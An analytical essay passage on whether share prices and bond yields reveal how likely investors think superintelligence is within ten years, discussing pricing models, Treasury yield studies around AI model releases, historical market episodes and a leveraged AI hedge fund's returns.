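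That loss applies equally to a bakery and an AI laboratory, so extinction risk alone would not make one outperform the other. Chow and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish shares from bonds either, because extinction sets the return on both to −100%. A war or a depression, by contrast, usually hurts shareholders more than holders of government bonds. Investors could therefore expect extinction even if comparing AI shares with an index showed no sign of it.

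### What a dollar is worth if superintelligence arrives

A reader of Baumann's post had raised "argument C", that there is no point in owning Alphabet shares if everyone ends up about equally well off. The size of this effect depends on the parameter γ. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if superintelligence arrives within ten years, and a buyer believes the chance is 10%. Ignoring the wait, the ticket pays $10 on average. But a buyer who expects to be ten times richer if superintelligence arrives has little need for another $100 in that future. With γ = 2, each of those dollars is worth a hundredth as much to her as a dollar in a future without superintelligence.

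We calculate what she would pay by multiplying each future's probability by its weight, which is the value of a dollar in that future. The future with superintelligence has a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 0.01, which multiply to 0.001. The future without it has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 1, which multiply to 0.9. The ticket's price is then $100 × 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.9), or about 11 cents. An observer who ignored the weights would conclude from that price that she put the chance of superintelligence at about 0.1%.

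The table repeats the calculation for other expectations, always with γ = 2. The last column starts from 11%, the probability implied by Anthropic's December price under Morningstar's base case and an average capture share of 2.5%.

| Investor's consumption if superintelligence arrives | Value of an extra dollar | A 10% belief is priced like | Belief behind an implied 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 0.01 | 0.1% | 93% |
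| Higher by half | 0.44 | 4.7% | 22% |
| Unchanged | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| Lower by a quarter | 1.78 | 16.5% | 6.5% |

The 93% figure overstates the effect because it bases the developer's profit on today's world output. If output also rose tenfold and the developer kept the same share of it, its profit would be ten times as large, and a belief of 53% would explain the price. That is still almost five times the 11% an observer would infer without the weights. A lower γ makes the effect smaller. With γ = 0.8, a 10% belief held by someone who expects to be ten times richer is priced like a 1.7% belief.

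A developer's profits can grow enough to outweigh this loss of value. If everyone becomes ten times richer and γ is 2, a company whose profit grows a hundredfold is worth as much to its shareholders as if neither its profit nor their wealth had changed. Baumann's scenario involves growth on this scale, since 5% of world output in 2018 was more than a hundred times Alphabet's yearly profit. His conclusion then depends on whether shareholders get rich because they own the right company or because everyone gets rich.

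This markdown mostly does not apply to profits earned before superintelligence. If AI became steadily more useful over the ten years, developers could earn large sums while most people still lived roughly as they do now. An investor with short timelines would value those profits normally, even if she thought money would hardly matter afterwards.

Chow and colleagues mention two cases in which a dollar would keep its value in a much richer world. First, new goods could give people new reasons to want money. A billionaire today can't buy a treatment that reverses ageing, but if superintelligence invented an expensive one, she might value an extra dollar as much as ever. Second, people may also care about how much they consume relative to others. If they cared about nothing else, growth that made everyone equally richer would leave the value of a dollar unchanged. In either case, the row for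 unchanged consumption would apply, and Baumann's simpler calculation would be right on this point.

### AI shares as insurance

The last row of the table describes people who would lose from superintelligence. A translator who expects AI to take her job would be poorer in the futures where AI companies do well. She might pay more for their shares than the expected profits justify, as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to receive in claims.

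*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) builds a model of share prices around this motive. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but according to his preface, AI generated most of the paper. He wrote an outline and a set of tests, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 produce five separate drafts, and picked the best one. The agents revised it until he was satisfied, and he then corrected a handful of errors by hand. He also says there that one of the three propositions, about when people would want to block AI development, is wrong as written. The model's share prices don't depend on it.

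The model has a typical household, which sets the prices of public shares, and a group of AI owners. The owners hold private stakes that the household cannot buy, such as founders' shares and stakes in companies that don't exist yet. Every year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. When one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends on public shares. This rises to 32% after the first singularity, because their dividends grow by a factor of 3.2 and those of other companies by only 1.2.

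In Chen's model, γ is 4, higher than most of the values discussed so far. A dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after a singularity as before it. The table shows the resulting price-to-dividend ratios.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
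| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is close to H, since it adds up to about 10% over ten years. With no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would cost about 9.5 times their dividends. At 1% a year and with no risk of extinction, AI shares cost almost three times that, so in this model Baumann is right that H would multiply the value of AI companies. Solving the equations again with the stated inputs gives the same 26.5 and 13.3, so the most important row of the table is correct even though an AI produced it.

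Extinction risk reduces the premium because the insurance pays out only if people survive. If a singularity has a one in five chance of causing extinction, AI shares lose 23% of their value in the 1% case and other shares lose 10%. AI shares lose more because more of their value comes from what happens after a singularity. A separate extinction risk would affect all shares equally, but here extinction replaces some of the futures that are best for AI companies.

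The model's result depends heavily on the household becoming poorer. If the household kept 80% of its share of consumption instead of half, it would consume 20% more after a singularity. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction, the same equations would then give a price of 10.0 times dividends for AI shares and 9.1 times for other shares. H would raise the price of AI shares by only about 5%.

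It isn't clear which case better describes the people who set share prices. Wealthy people own much of the stock market. They depend less on wages than the translator does, and their existing shares could make them richer if AI succeeds, so they would not need the insurance. Chen cites as evidence the Nasdaq Composite, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part of the gap and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

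The model also predicts that most of the premium would disappear if the household could buy the private stakes. Anthropic's listing is a small step in that direction, since the public can now own part of a leading developer. But listings can't give investors a stake in companies that haven't been founded yet.

Some people want more money if superintelligence is near even though they don't expect to become poorer. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* gave the example of donors who hope to influence how AI turns out. They could accomplish more with a dollar if timelines are short, so they may find AI shares worth buying even at a price too high for an ordinary investor. There are probably too few such donors to affect the price of Nvidia, but a purchase can reflect what the buyer wants the money for as well as how likely she thinks superintelligence is.

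### Comparing AI shares with other shares

If faster growth raises interest rates, it lowers the present value of every company's future profits. A reader on the forum LessWrong told Chow and colleagues that comparing AI shares with other shares should therefore remove this effect. If higher rates reduce both prices by 30%, the ratio between them stays the same.

Matthew Barnett made the same point when he defended his tweet about chipmakers. He agreed that faster growth could lower share prices in general, but expected chipmakers to do better than the average company. Most large chipmakers are publicly traded and private competitors would struggle to replace them, so they also avoid much of the problem that the winners from AI may be private companies. He concluded that chip shares are still quite valuable evidence, and he was not convinced that interest rates are more reliable.

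Comparing an AI developer's share price with an ordinary company's largely removes the effect of interest rates if both earn their profits at about the same time. But higher rates reduce the present value of later profits more. Suppose the ordinary company's profits arrive in ten years on average and the AI developer's in twenty. If the discount rate rises from 5% to 8%, the ordinary company loses 25% of its value and the developer loses 43%. Investors would have to raise their forecast of the developer's profits by about a third, relative to the other company's, to keep the ratio of the two prices unchanged. The AI developer's shares could therefore underperform even as investors became more confident in AI.

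This effect may be weak. Advisor Perspectives' *The Duration of Value And Growth* (2021) compared growth shares, whose buyers pay mainly for distant profits, with value shares, which are cheap relative to current profits. Over the long run, the two groups had not differed much in how they responded to interest rates. Very short timelines would also bring a developer's profits closer, which would make their present value less sensitive to rates. A chipmaker like Nvidia, which already has large profits, is less exposed than a developer that is still losing money.

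A dollar is also worth less in a rich world, and comparing two shares does not remove this effect, because the two companies' payouts don't rise equally if superintelligence arrives. Suppose an AI share and an ordinary share both pay $100 if it doesn't arrive. If it does, the AI share pays $2,000 and the ordinary share still pays $100. The table shows what an investor who believes H would pay for each share, with γ = 2 and ignoring the wait for the payout.

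| Investor's consumption if superintelligence arrives | AI share | Ordinary share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | $92 | $90 | 1.02 |
| Higher by half | $179 | $94 | 1.9 |
| Unchanged | $290 | $100 | 2.9 |
| Lower by a quarter | $446 | $108 | 4.1 |

All four investors give superintelligence a 10% chance, but the first would pay only 2% more for the AI share and the last would pay four times as much. A sceptic who put the chance at about 0.1% and expected to live as before if it arrived would also pay 2% more. We can't tell from the ratio of the two prices whether an investor is this sceptic or someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance and expects it to make everyone rich.

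## What bond yields say about the same question

People who expect superintelligence to make everyone rich may pay little more for AI shares than sceptics would, but they also have little reason to save. If many people expect this, interest rates will rise, so the belief could noticeably affect bond prices even if it barely affects share prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based *AGI and the EMH* on this idea. A government bond is a loan to the government, and its yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until the government repays. A buyer who pays less for the same repayments earns a higher yield, so bond prices fall when yields rise. US government bonds are called Treasuries. Most repay a fixed number of dollars, but the amount owed on inflation-protected Treasuries, known as TIPS, rises with consumer prices. The yield on TIPS is therefore a fairly direct measure of the real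 interest rate.

A bondholder receives the same payment whether the winner is OpenAI, Anthropic or a company nobody has founded yet, and whether its shareholders keep 5% of the gains or nothing. Bond yields therefore don't depend on two of the least certain inputs in the premium formula, the chance of picking the winner and the capture share. Expecting extinction and expecting to be much richer also both raise interest rates, whereas they have opposing effects on stock prices. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects her income to stay the same. She should want to borrow at any rate below 100%, because even at 100% she would owe $20 on a $10 loan but have only a 50% chance of having to repay it.

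Interest rates do seem to track growth. Chow and colleagues plotted real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against later growth and found that higher rates tended to precede faster growth. Their later paper also uses inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates where no inflation-protected bonds exist. There is much less evidence on extinction, and it comes from how individuals respond when their own life expectancy changes. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

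### How far short timelines would raise rates

Chow and colleagues estimate what timelines imply for interest rates by putting AI forecasts into the standard interest-rate equation, with γ = 1 and impatience of 1% a year. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Without AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much different timelines add to the 30-year rate. The row for H, Baumann's 10% chance within ten years, is calculated with the same equations, assuming that the yearly chance stays the same afterwards.

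| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 10% within ten years (H) | about 1 point |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Ajeya Cotra's forecast) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a real yield of −2.4%. No real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years, and that either those timelines are wrong or bonds are badly mispriced.

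But the timelines they call decisively rejected give transformative AI a 50% chance within five or ten years, while H gives it only 10%. A ten-year bond still pays in full in the other 90% of cases. Even a buyer who considers the money worthless once superintelligence arrives would therefore pay only 10% less for the bond, which would raise its yield by about one percentage point. For the same reason, interest rates in the model hardly depend on whether AI brings riches or extinction. Moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate under Cotra's forecast only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

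An effect of one point is hard to find when the model's error is already larger than that. For a world without transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate in 2022. Chow and colleagues say this is a known fault of such simple models and that the difference between timelines is more informative than the level. That is a good defence when the difference is 6.5 or 13 points. But for H, an observer would need to know to within a fraction of a point what the real rate would have been if nobody believed in superintelligence.

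### Yields around 30 model releases

Studying changes in yields instead of their level avoids this problem. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines Treasury yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. The standard theory predicts that long-term yields will rise if a release persuades investors that transformative AI is closer.

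Yields fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities (the time until the government repays the bond). Most of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. Real yields fell too, so lower inflation expectations can't be the whole explanation.

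Other news often moves yields by a tenth of a point, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be coincidence. In one test, they drew fake release dates at random within each calendar year, 5,000 times, and counted how often yields changed as much around the fake dates as around the real ones. In another, they kept the real dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction, which allows for the possibility that laboratories time their releases in response to one another. They ran both tests on the 15 trading days on either side of each release, then on the 30 trading days on either side.

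They also divided the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system changed around each one. The forecast date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. The table gives p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of changes at least this large if releases had no effect.

| Releases | Fake dates, 15 days | Fake dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
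|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The result for all releases is significant at the usual 0.05 level in only one of the four tests. It is much stronger for the releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. Over the 15-day window, ten-year real yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 means a perfect match in order). Over 30 days, the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

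The pattern does not depend on any single release. This matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the collapse alone could have moved yields. But leaving out certain sets of two or three releases does make the result insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares around the same dates and found little beyond ordinary movements, so someone who watched only share prices would have concluded that investors were not reacting.

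Andrews and Farboodi first circulated the study in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) and have since revised it substantially. In September 2025 they were still using only releases from 2023 and 2024, and they read the falling yields as a sign of lower expected growth, lower odds of an extreme outcome, or both. The 2026 version nearly doubles the sample and treats that reading as one of several. It concludes that investors seem to "take seriously the possibility of transformative AI", but this finding doesn't show how likely they think it is.

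### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

In September 2026, Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed." In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with γ = 2, the average release lowers expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Disappointment also fits badly with the forecasts, because yields fell most when forecasters thought AI had advanced faster than expected. In an efficient market, investors should not be disappointed on average. If releases regularly fell short, traders would learn to expect it and buy bonds well in advance. A sample of 30 releases could still disappoint on average, but only by chance.

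Investors might instead have concluded that extreme outcomes were less likely. For example, a capable model that behaves well could reduce fears of extinction. If this were the only explanation for the data, each release would have to lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, for years more than a decade ahead, by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points across all the releases. A probability can't fall below zero, so unless other news raised the estimate between releases, it must have been at least 2.9% a year in late 2022. That is close to the 3% to 4% a year in the Cotra forecast for the 2030s and 2040s, which Chow and colleagues had said the market did not share.

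Andrews and Farboodi test this explanation by comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS. If money ceases to matter, an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS due on the same day both become worthless, so a change in the odds of that happening should move both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS around the releases. Changed odds of an extreme outcome therefore can't fully explain the price changes, although the difference is only marginally significant for bonds of about nine years.

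Good news about AI could also make government bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from the fact that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. According to Congressional Budget Office figures, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. By the paper's calculation, an extra 0.1 points of growth raises the value of the government's $32 trillion of debt by $1.3 trillion and lowers ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points.

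This explanation requires only a small change in investors' beliefs. Kung and Paron cite a fall of 0.09 percentage points in the ten-year yield around releases in the 2025 sample, and calculate that a rise of little more than 0.01 percentage points in expected growth would be enough to explain it. The explanation also depends on Congress leaving tax rates alone, and they point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of insurance against an American government default within five years. If investors thought the debt had become safer, that price should have fallen around the releases, but it did not fall consistently. However, the insurance doesn't cover inflation, and much of the benefit Kung and Paron describe would come after the five years.

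Other economists explain the fall by how AI distributes wealth. Ricardo Caballero, whose work Andrews and Farboodi discuss, argues that an AI boom enriches wealthy households that save much of what they gain, and their savings push rates down. Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model in which AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds get poorer. The safe interest rate in his model falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The translator who buys AI shares in case she loses her job might also buy Treasuries for the same reason.

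Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would weaken the rise in interest rates but not prevent it, because prices mostly reflect the wishes of wealthy investors and growth of 30% a year would have to benefit the whole economy. Maresca himself once found the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose share of AI's future income depends on how wealthy they are when it arrives, and in that model, interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. New kinds of goods, for instance, would give people a reason to keep saving. So even the direction of the effect on interest rates depends on what kind of wealth people expect.

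### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) casts doubt on whether yields respond to AI progress at all. Björkegren added open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Over 15 trading days either side of a release, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. Real yields moved about half as much, in the same directions. When he pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

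Open and closed models use similar technology, so both kinds of release should bring transformative AI closer. If yields were responding to timelines, they should move the same way after both. Open models are usually less advanced, but Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best model available explained the difference in yield movements. He suggests that open models may lead many more companies to invest, which would raise demand for loans, or that investors expect open and closed AI to benefit different people. He also says release dates may be systematically linked to market movements for reasons other than AI progress, though the link would have to differ between open and closed models.

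His results conflict with those of Andrews and Farboodi on the point that matters most for timelines. He finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. Andrews and Farboodi still find their pattern after adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, but it is statistically weaker. With so few releases, many only days apart in 2025, small changes in the list can change the result.

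Even if every fall in yields around a release was genuine, other forces more than cancelled them out. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point would add up to three points, yet the ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 1.84% at an auction in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*).

### Real rates at the end of 2026

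Real rates have since risen sharply. On November 23, 2026, TIPS yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Four days earlier, the government had sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002. The ten-year real yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, during the dot-com boom.

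The ten-year rate has therefore risen about a percentage point in a year, roughly what H would add. If the entire rise in the 30-year rate since the end of 2022 were due to AI, Chow and colleagues' model would imply a 16% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Measuring the rise from the beginning of 2022, when the rate was −0.4%, gives 32%.

Most of the rise probably has other causes. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the 2026 increase mostly to an inflation shock. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October and that traders were almost certain the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise its own interest rate in December. The government also has to find buyers for more and more debt. The Congressional Budget Office projection that Kung and Paron use shows the debt growing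 from 100% of yearly output to 172% by 2055.

AI adds to the demand for loans too. Halperin told Roytburg that some of the rise in rates since 2021 comes from the large cloud companies' investment, which is now about 2% of American output a year. That spending can raise rates even if bond investors have no opinion about superintelligence, because companies building data centres draw on the same savings as everyone else. His rule of thumb is that each extra point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates, so growth of 10% would mean rates near 10%. In a survey he helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a point to growth. An effect that small would be even harder to find in the data than H.

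The real rate is also difficult to measure precisely enough. It rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). At the November auction, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields implied inflation of only 2.15% a year for the next decade. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that Enna considers this unrealistically low, because inflation averaged about 3.4% over the past decade. If investors expect 3.4%, the ordinary ten-year Treasury yields about 1.65% after inflation instead of 2.9%. That difference is larger than the whole effect of H.

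### Whether bonds confirm the verdict from shares

Bond yields put a rough ceiling on how likely investors think superintelligence is, provided they expect money to be worthless once it arrives. An investor who would accept a real return of zero if superintelligence were impossible needs 2.78% a year to make up for a 24% chance that it arrives within ten years. If she would accept −1%, about the level of early 2022, the ceiling rises to 31%. Both figures are well below 50%, so anyone who thinks investors privately consider superintelligence more likely than not within ten years has to explain why they lend to the government at such low rates.

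H is well below the ceiling, so bonds don't support Baumann's claim that the market confidently rejects H. The ceiling also disappears if investors expect a dollar to be worth as much to them after superintelligence as before, because they then have no reason to demand a higher yield, however likely they think superintelligence is.

That buyer would also pay the most for AI shares relative to her belief, apart from people who expect to become poorer. H can raise share prices a great deal and leave bond yields almost unchanged if money keeps its value, but if money loses its value, H raises yields by about a percentage point and has little effect on share prices. Someone who checks both markets is therefore less likely to miss a widespread belief in short timelines than someone who looks only at Alphabet. But a belief as weak as 10% could still go unnoticed in both, because its effect can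 be hidden by company news in shares and by a few months of inflation news in bonds.

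## Whether investors would notice, and how much weight their prices deserve

Suppose the public evidence justifies a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years. Share prices can reflect this only if investors notice it and have enough money to act on it. In *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, Baumann gives a reason to expect they would: a believer in H can "just buy AI companies."

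An investor who took H seriously early would not have to wait for superintelligence to profit. On the cautious assumptions used for Alphabet in 2018, H adds about 45% to the share price. A fund that bought $1 billion of shares before other investors took H seriously would gain $450 million once they did. A few such funds might be enough to start the correction. When readers of *AGI and the EMH* debated the essay with Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, its defenders stressed that the best-informed traders have the most influence on a market price, so it is not like the result of a vote.

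Share prices contain information about companies' futures. Alpha Architect (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the fund manager BlackRock followed more than 3,000 American shares from 2004 to 2024. They found that a company's share price, relative to the accounting value of its assets, helped to predict its cash flow a year later, even after allowing for its current profitability. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher, the predicted cash flow was nearly 14% of the company's assets instead of roughly 10%. Over the period, prices became better at predicting revenue but worse at predicting profit margins.

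These forecasts look one year ahead, but H covers ten. The finding about margins matters because the capture share depends on the developer's margin. Investors could foresee enormous sales of AI and still misjudge how much of the money shareholders would keep.

### Lithium, war and the pandemic

Defenders of market forecasts often cite a story about the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, and wanted to know which metal fuelled the new bomb. A colleague who knew refused to tell him, so he compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium and thorium. Only the shares of Lithium Corporation of America had risen steeply. He wrote a paper correctly naming lithium, and RAND made him withdraw it within days.

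Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the lost study from share prices in old newspapers. The United States first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb on March 1, 1954. Within three weeks, Lithium Corporation's shares had risen 48%. They ended the month up 28%, compared with 2.3% for the Dow Jones index of large companies, and returned 461% over the year.

Newhard's prices don't quite match Alchian's recollection. He remembered the shares climbing from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test, and then levelling off. Newhard found little movement until about two months before the test, and large gains after it. Some traders seem to have known in advance, but much of the rise came when they could already have heard that the test had succeeded.

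Still, Lithium Corporation's shares rose while most of the public had no idea what was in the bomb, so a few informed people can move a price. This was easier because the company was small and sold mainly one product. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because they were too large and diversified for their bomb materials to affect their share prices noticeably. In 2018, Alphabet was also too large and diversified for a single project to have a noticeable effect. The people who knew about lithium also had a fact to trade on, whereas nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive.

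Bond investors did much worse in the summer of 1914. The prices of the great powers' government bonds barely fell for nearly four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on June 28. They fell in the last week of July, and on July 31 the London Stock Exchange closed for five months. The historian Niall Ferguson has argued from such prices that the war took investors by surprise.

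However, investors could have been somewhat worried without bond prices moving much. If they had seen a 10% chance of a war that would cost bondholders a quarter of their money, they would have paid only 2.5% less for the bonds. Investors also had reason to stay calm, because several earlier crises had ended without a general war.

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic is a more recent example. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020. The S&P 500 rose about 2% over the next four weeks and reached a record on February 19, although some people who followed the infection figures already expected a pandemic. By March 23, the index had fallen 34%. Investors reacted about a month late to a danger that epidemiologists had described for decades. But the index regained its record in August, so the February prices were less wrong about the long-term value of companies than the crash suggests.

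A month's delay would hardly matter to Baumann, who was looking at four years of prices. A bigger worry is that superintelligence, unlike wars and pandemics, has no precedent. One reader of his post thought traders seldom consider "weird tail possibilities that have never happened in history." Three famous cases can't show how often markets get such questions right, because people remember the most spectacular successes and failures.

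### Whether believers have enough money

In the debate over *AGI and the EMH*, one commenter estimated that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly had less than $1 trillion in total. He argued that even $1 trillion would buy only a small part of the chip, cloud and AI industries, and that investors who disagreed would sell to the believers as prices rose. For comparison, Nvidia alone lost more than $2 trillion of market value after its peak in October 2026.

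A simple model shows how much the believers' money matters. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if superintelligence arrives within ten years. Believers in H put the chance at 10% and everyone else puts it at 1%. If all of them bet so as to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by how much money each has. With w for the believers' share of the money,

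price = $100 × (w × 10% + (1 − w) × 1%)

| Believers' share of the money | Price of the ticket |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1.09 |
| 5% | $1.45 |
| 20% | $2.80 |
| 50% | $5.50 |

Even if believers in H owned a fifth of all the money, an observer would infer a probability of only 2.8% from the price. H could be correct, and thousands of well-funded people could know it, while the probability inferred from the price stayed well below 10%.

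Chow and colleagues objected that this kind of reasoning would imply that prices never respond to anything. They pointed out that a price can change without much trading, and cited the no-trade theorem. According to this theorem, if all traders are rational and start from the same assumptions, nobody will sell to a buyer who knows more. Sellers infer from her offer that the share is worth more, so they raise their price before she can buy.

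The theorem requires the sellers to believe that the buyer knows more than they do. That could easily happen with lithium, since few investors held firm views on bomb fuel and a sudden wave of buying would look like a sign of inside knowledge. But an investor who has heard the case for short timelines and thinks it is nonsense has no reason to raise his price when a believer wants to buy, and will be glad to sell. Another participant in the debate asked for a description of a world where most bankers and billionaires reject the idea that AGI will arrive within 30 years but prices imply that it will. He couldn't see what would stop the majority from trading prices back to where they were.

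In theory, the believers should eventually win because traders who are right get richer, but this takes a long time when the bet is on a single unlikely event. Suppose believers own 5% of the money and buy tickets at $1.45. If superintelligence arrives, their money grows almost sevenfold and they own about a third of the total. If it doesn't, their share falls to 4.6%. Even if the believers are right that the probability is 10%, they lose money nine times out of ten.

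Markets correct mistakes faster when they get regular feedback, such as quarterly earnings. Investors who believe in short AI timelines can therefore get rich by betting on AI sales long before superintelligence arrives, but their success will mainly correct the market's forecasts of sales.

### Short deadlines and borrowed money

Most professional investors also have to satisfy clients. A reader of Baumann's post pointed out that people who invest other people's money tend to rely on past data and forecast conservatively. They also have good reasons to avoid a bet that takes ten years to pay off. Suppose H would add 45% to Alphabet's price, spread evenly over ten years as other investors came to agree. That is less than 4% a year. The gap between Alphabet's yearly return and the Nasdaq-100's has had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. A manager who bought the shares for this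 reason would have a nearly 40% chance of trailing the index after three years, and many of her clients might have left by then.

Borrowing makes the deadlines even shorter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024 to bet on rapid AI progress. In his November 2026 letter to investors, he still expected superintelligence in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*), so probably few investors have shorter timelines.

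The fund's returns in the table come from three reports. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* covers early 2025, and *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), a German stock-market report, covers the full year 2025 and July 2026. The other figures come from IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

| Period | Return |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% (S&P 500: +6%) |
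| All of 2025 | +193% |
| First half of 2026 | +439% |
| July 2026 | −67% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

The July loss had little to do with AI's capabilities. The fund held about four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own capital, so a fall of about 17% in the shares could wipe out two-thirds of that capital. The banks that had lent it money demanded more collateral, and on July 30 the fund sold most of its listed shares to a larger hedge fund, Citadel. According to the German report, those shares rose by 20% or more the same day.

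Baumann expected informed believers to correct a low price by buying. But Aschenbrenner, one of the most committed believers, had to sell AI shares after they had already fallen. He concluded that being too early is the same as being wrong. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* reports that he promised a more cautious approach to risk, and that the fund may reduce its stake in Anthropic, although he was "highly bullish" at the offer price. A careful believer spreads her money over many investments, so she moves each price less.

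### What the early investors got right

Someone who put $100 into the Situational Awareness fund at the start of 2025 would have had about $550 at the end of September 2026, even after the fund's heavy losses in July. But someone who put in $100 at the end of June 2026 would have had only $35. The fund began with about $225 million, and its holdings peaked at about $45 billion, including loans and private stakes. It therefore had much more money at risk during the loss than during most of the gains. Borrowing magnifies good luck as much as bad. The fund became famous because of its high returns, and funds with similar beliefs but poor returns probably get much less press.

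The gains still suggest that investors had underestimated something. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* summarises his idea as a prediction that AI would require a huge expansion of chips, memory, data centres and power supply. That expansion is happening, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence, so an investor who expected AI to remain an ordinary, very popular product could have made the same purchases. The fund's bet against software companies such as Adobe, which AI was supposed to hurt, went badly.

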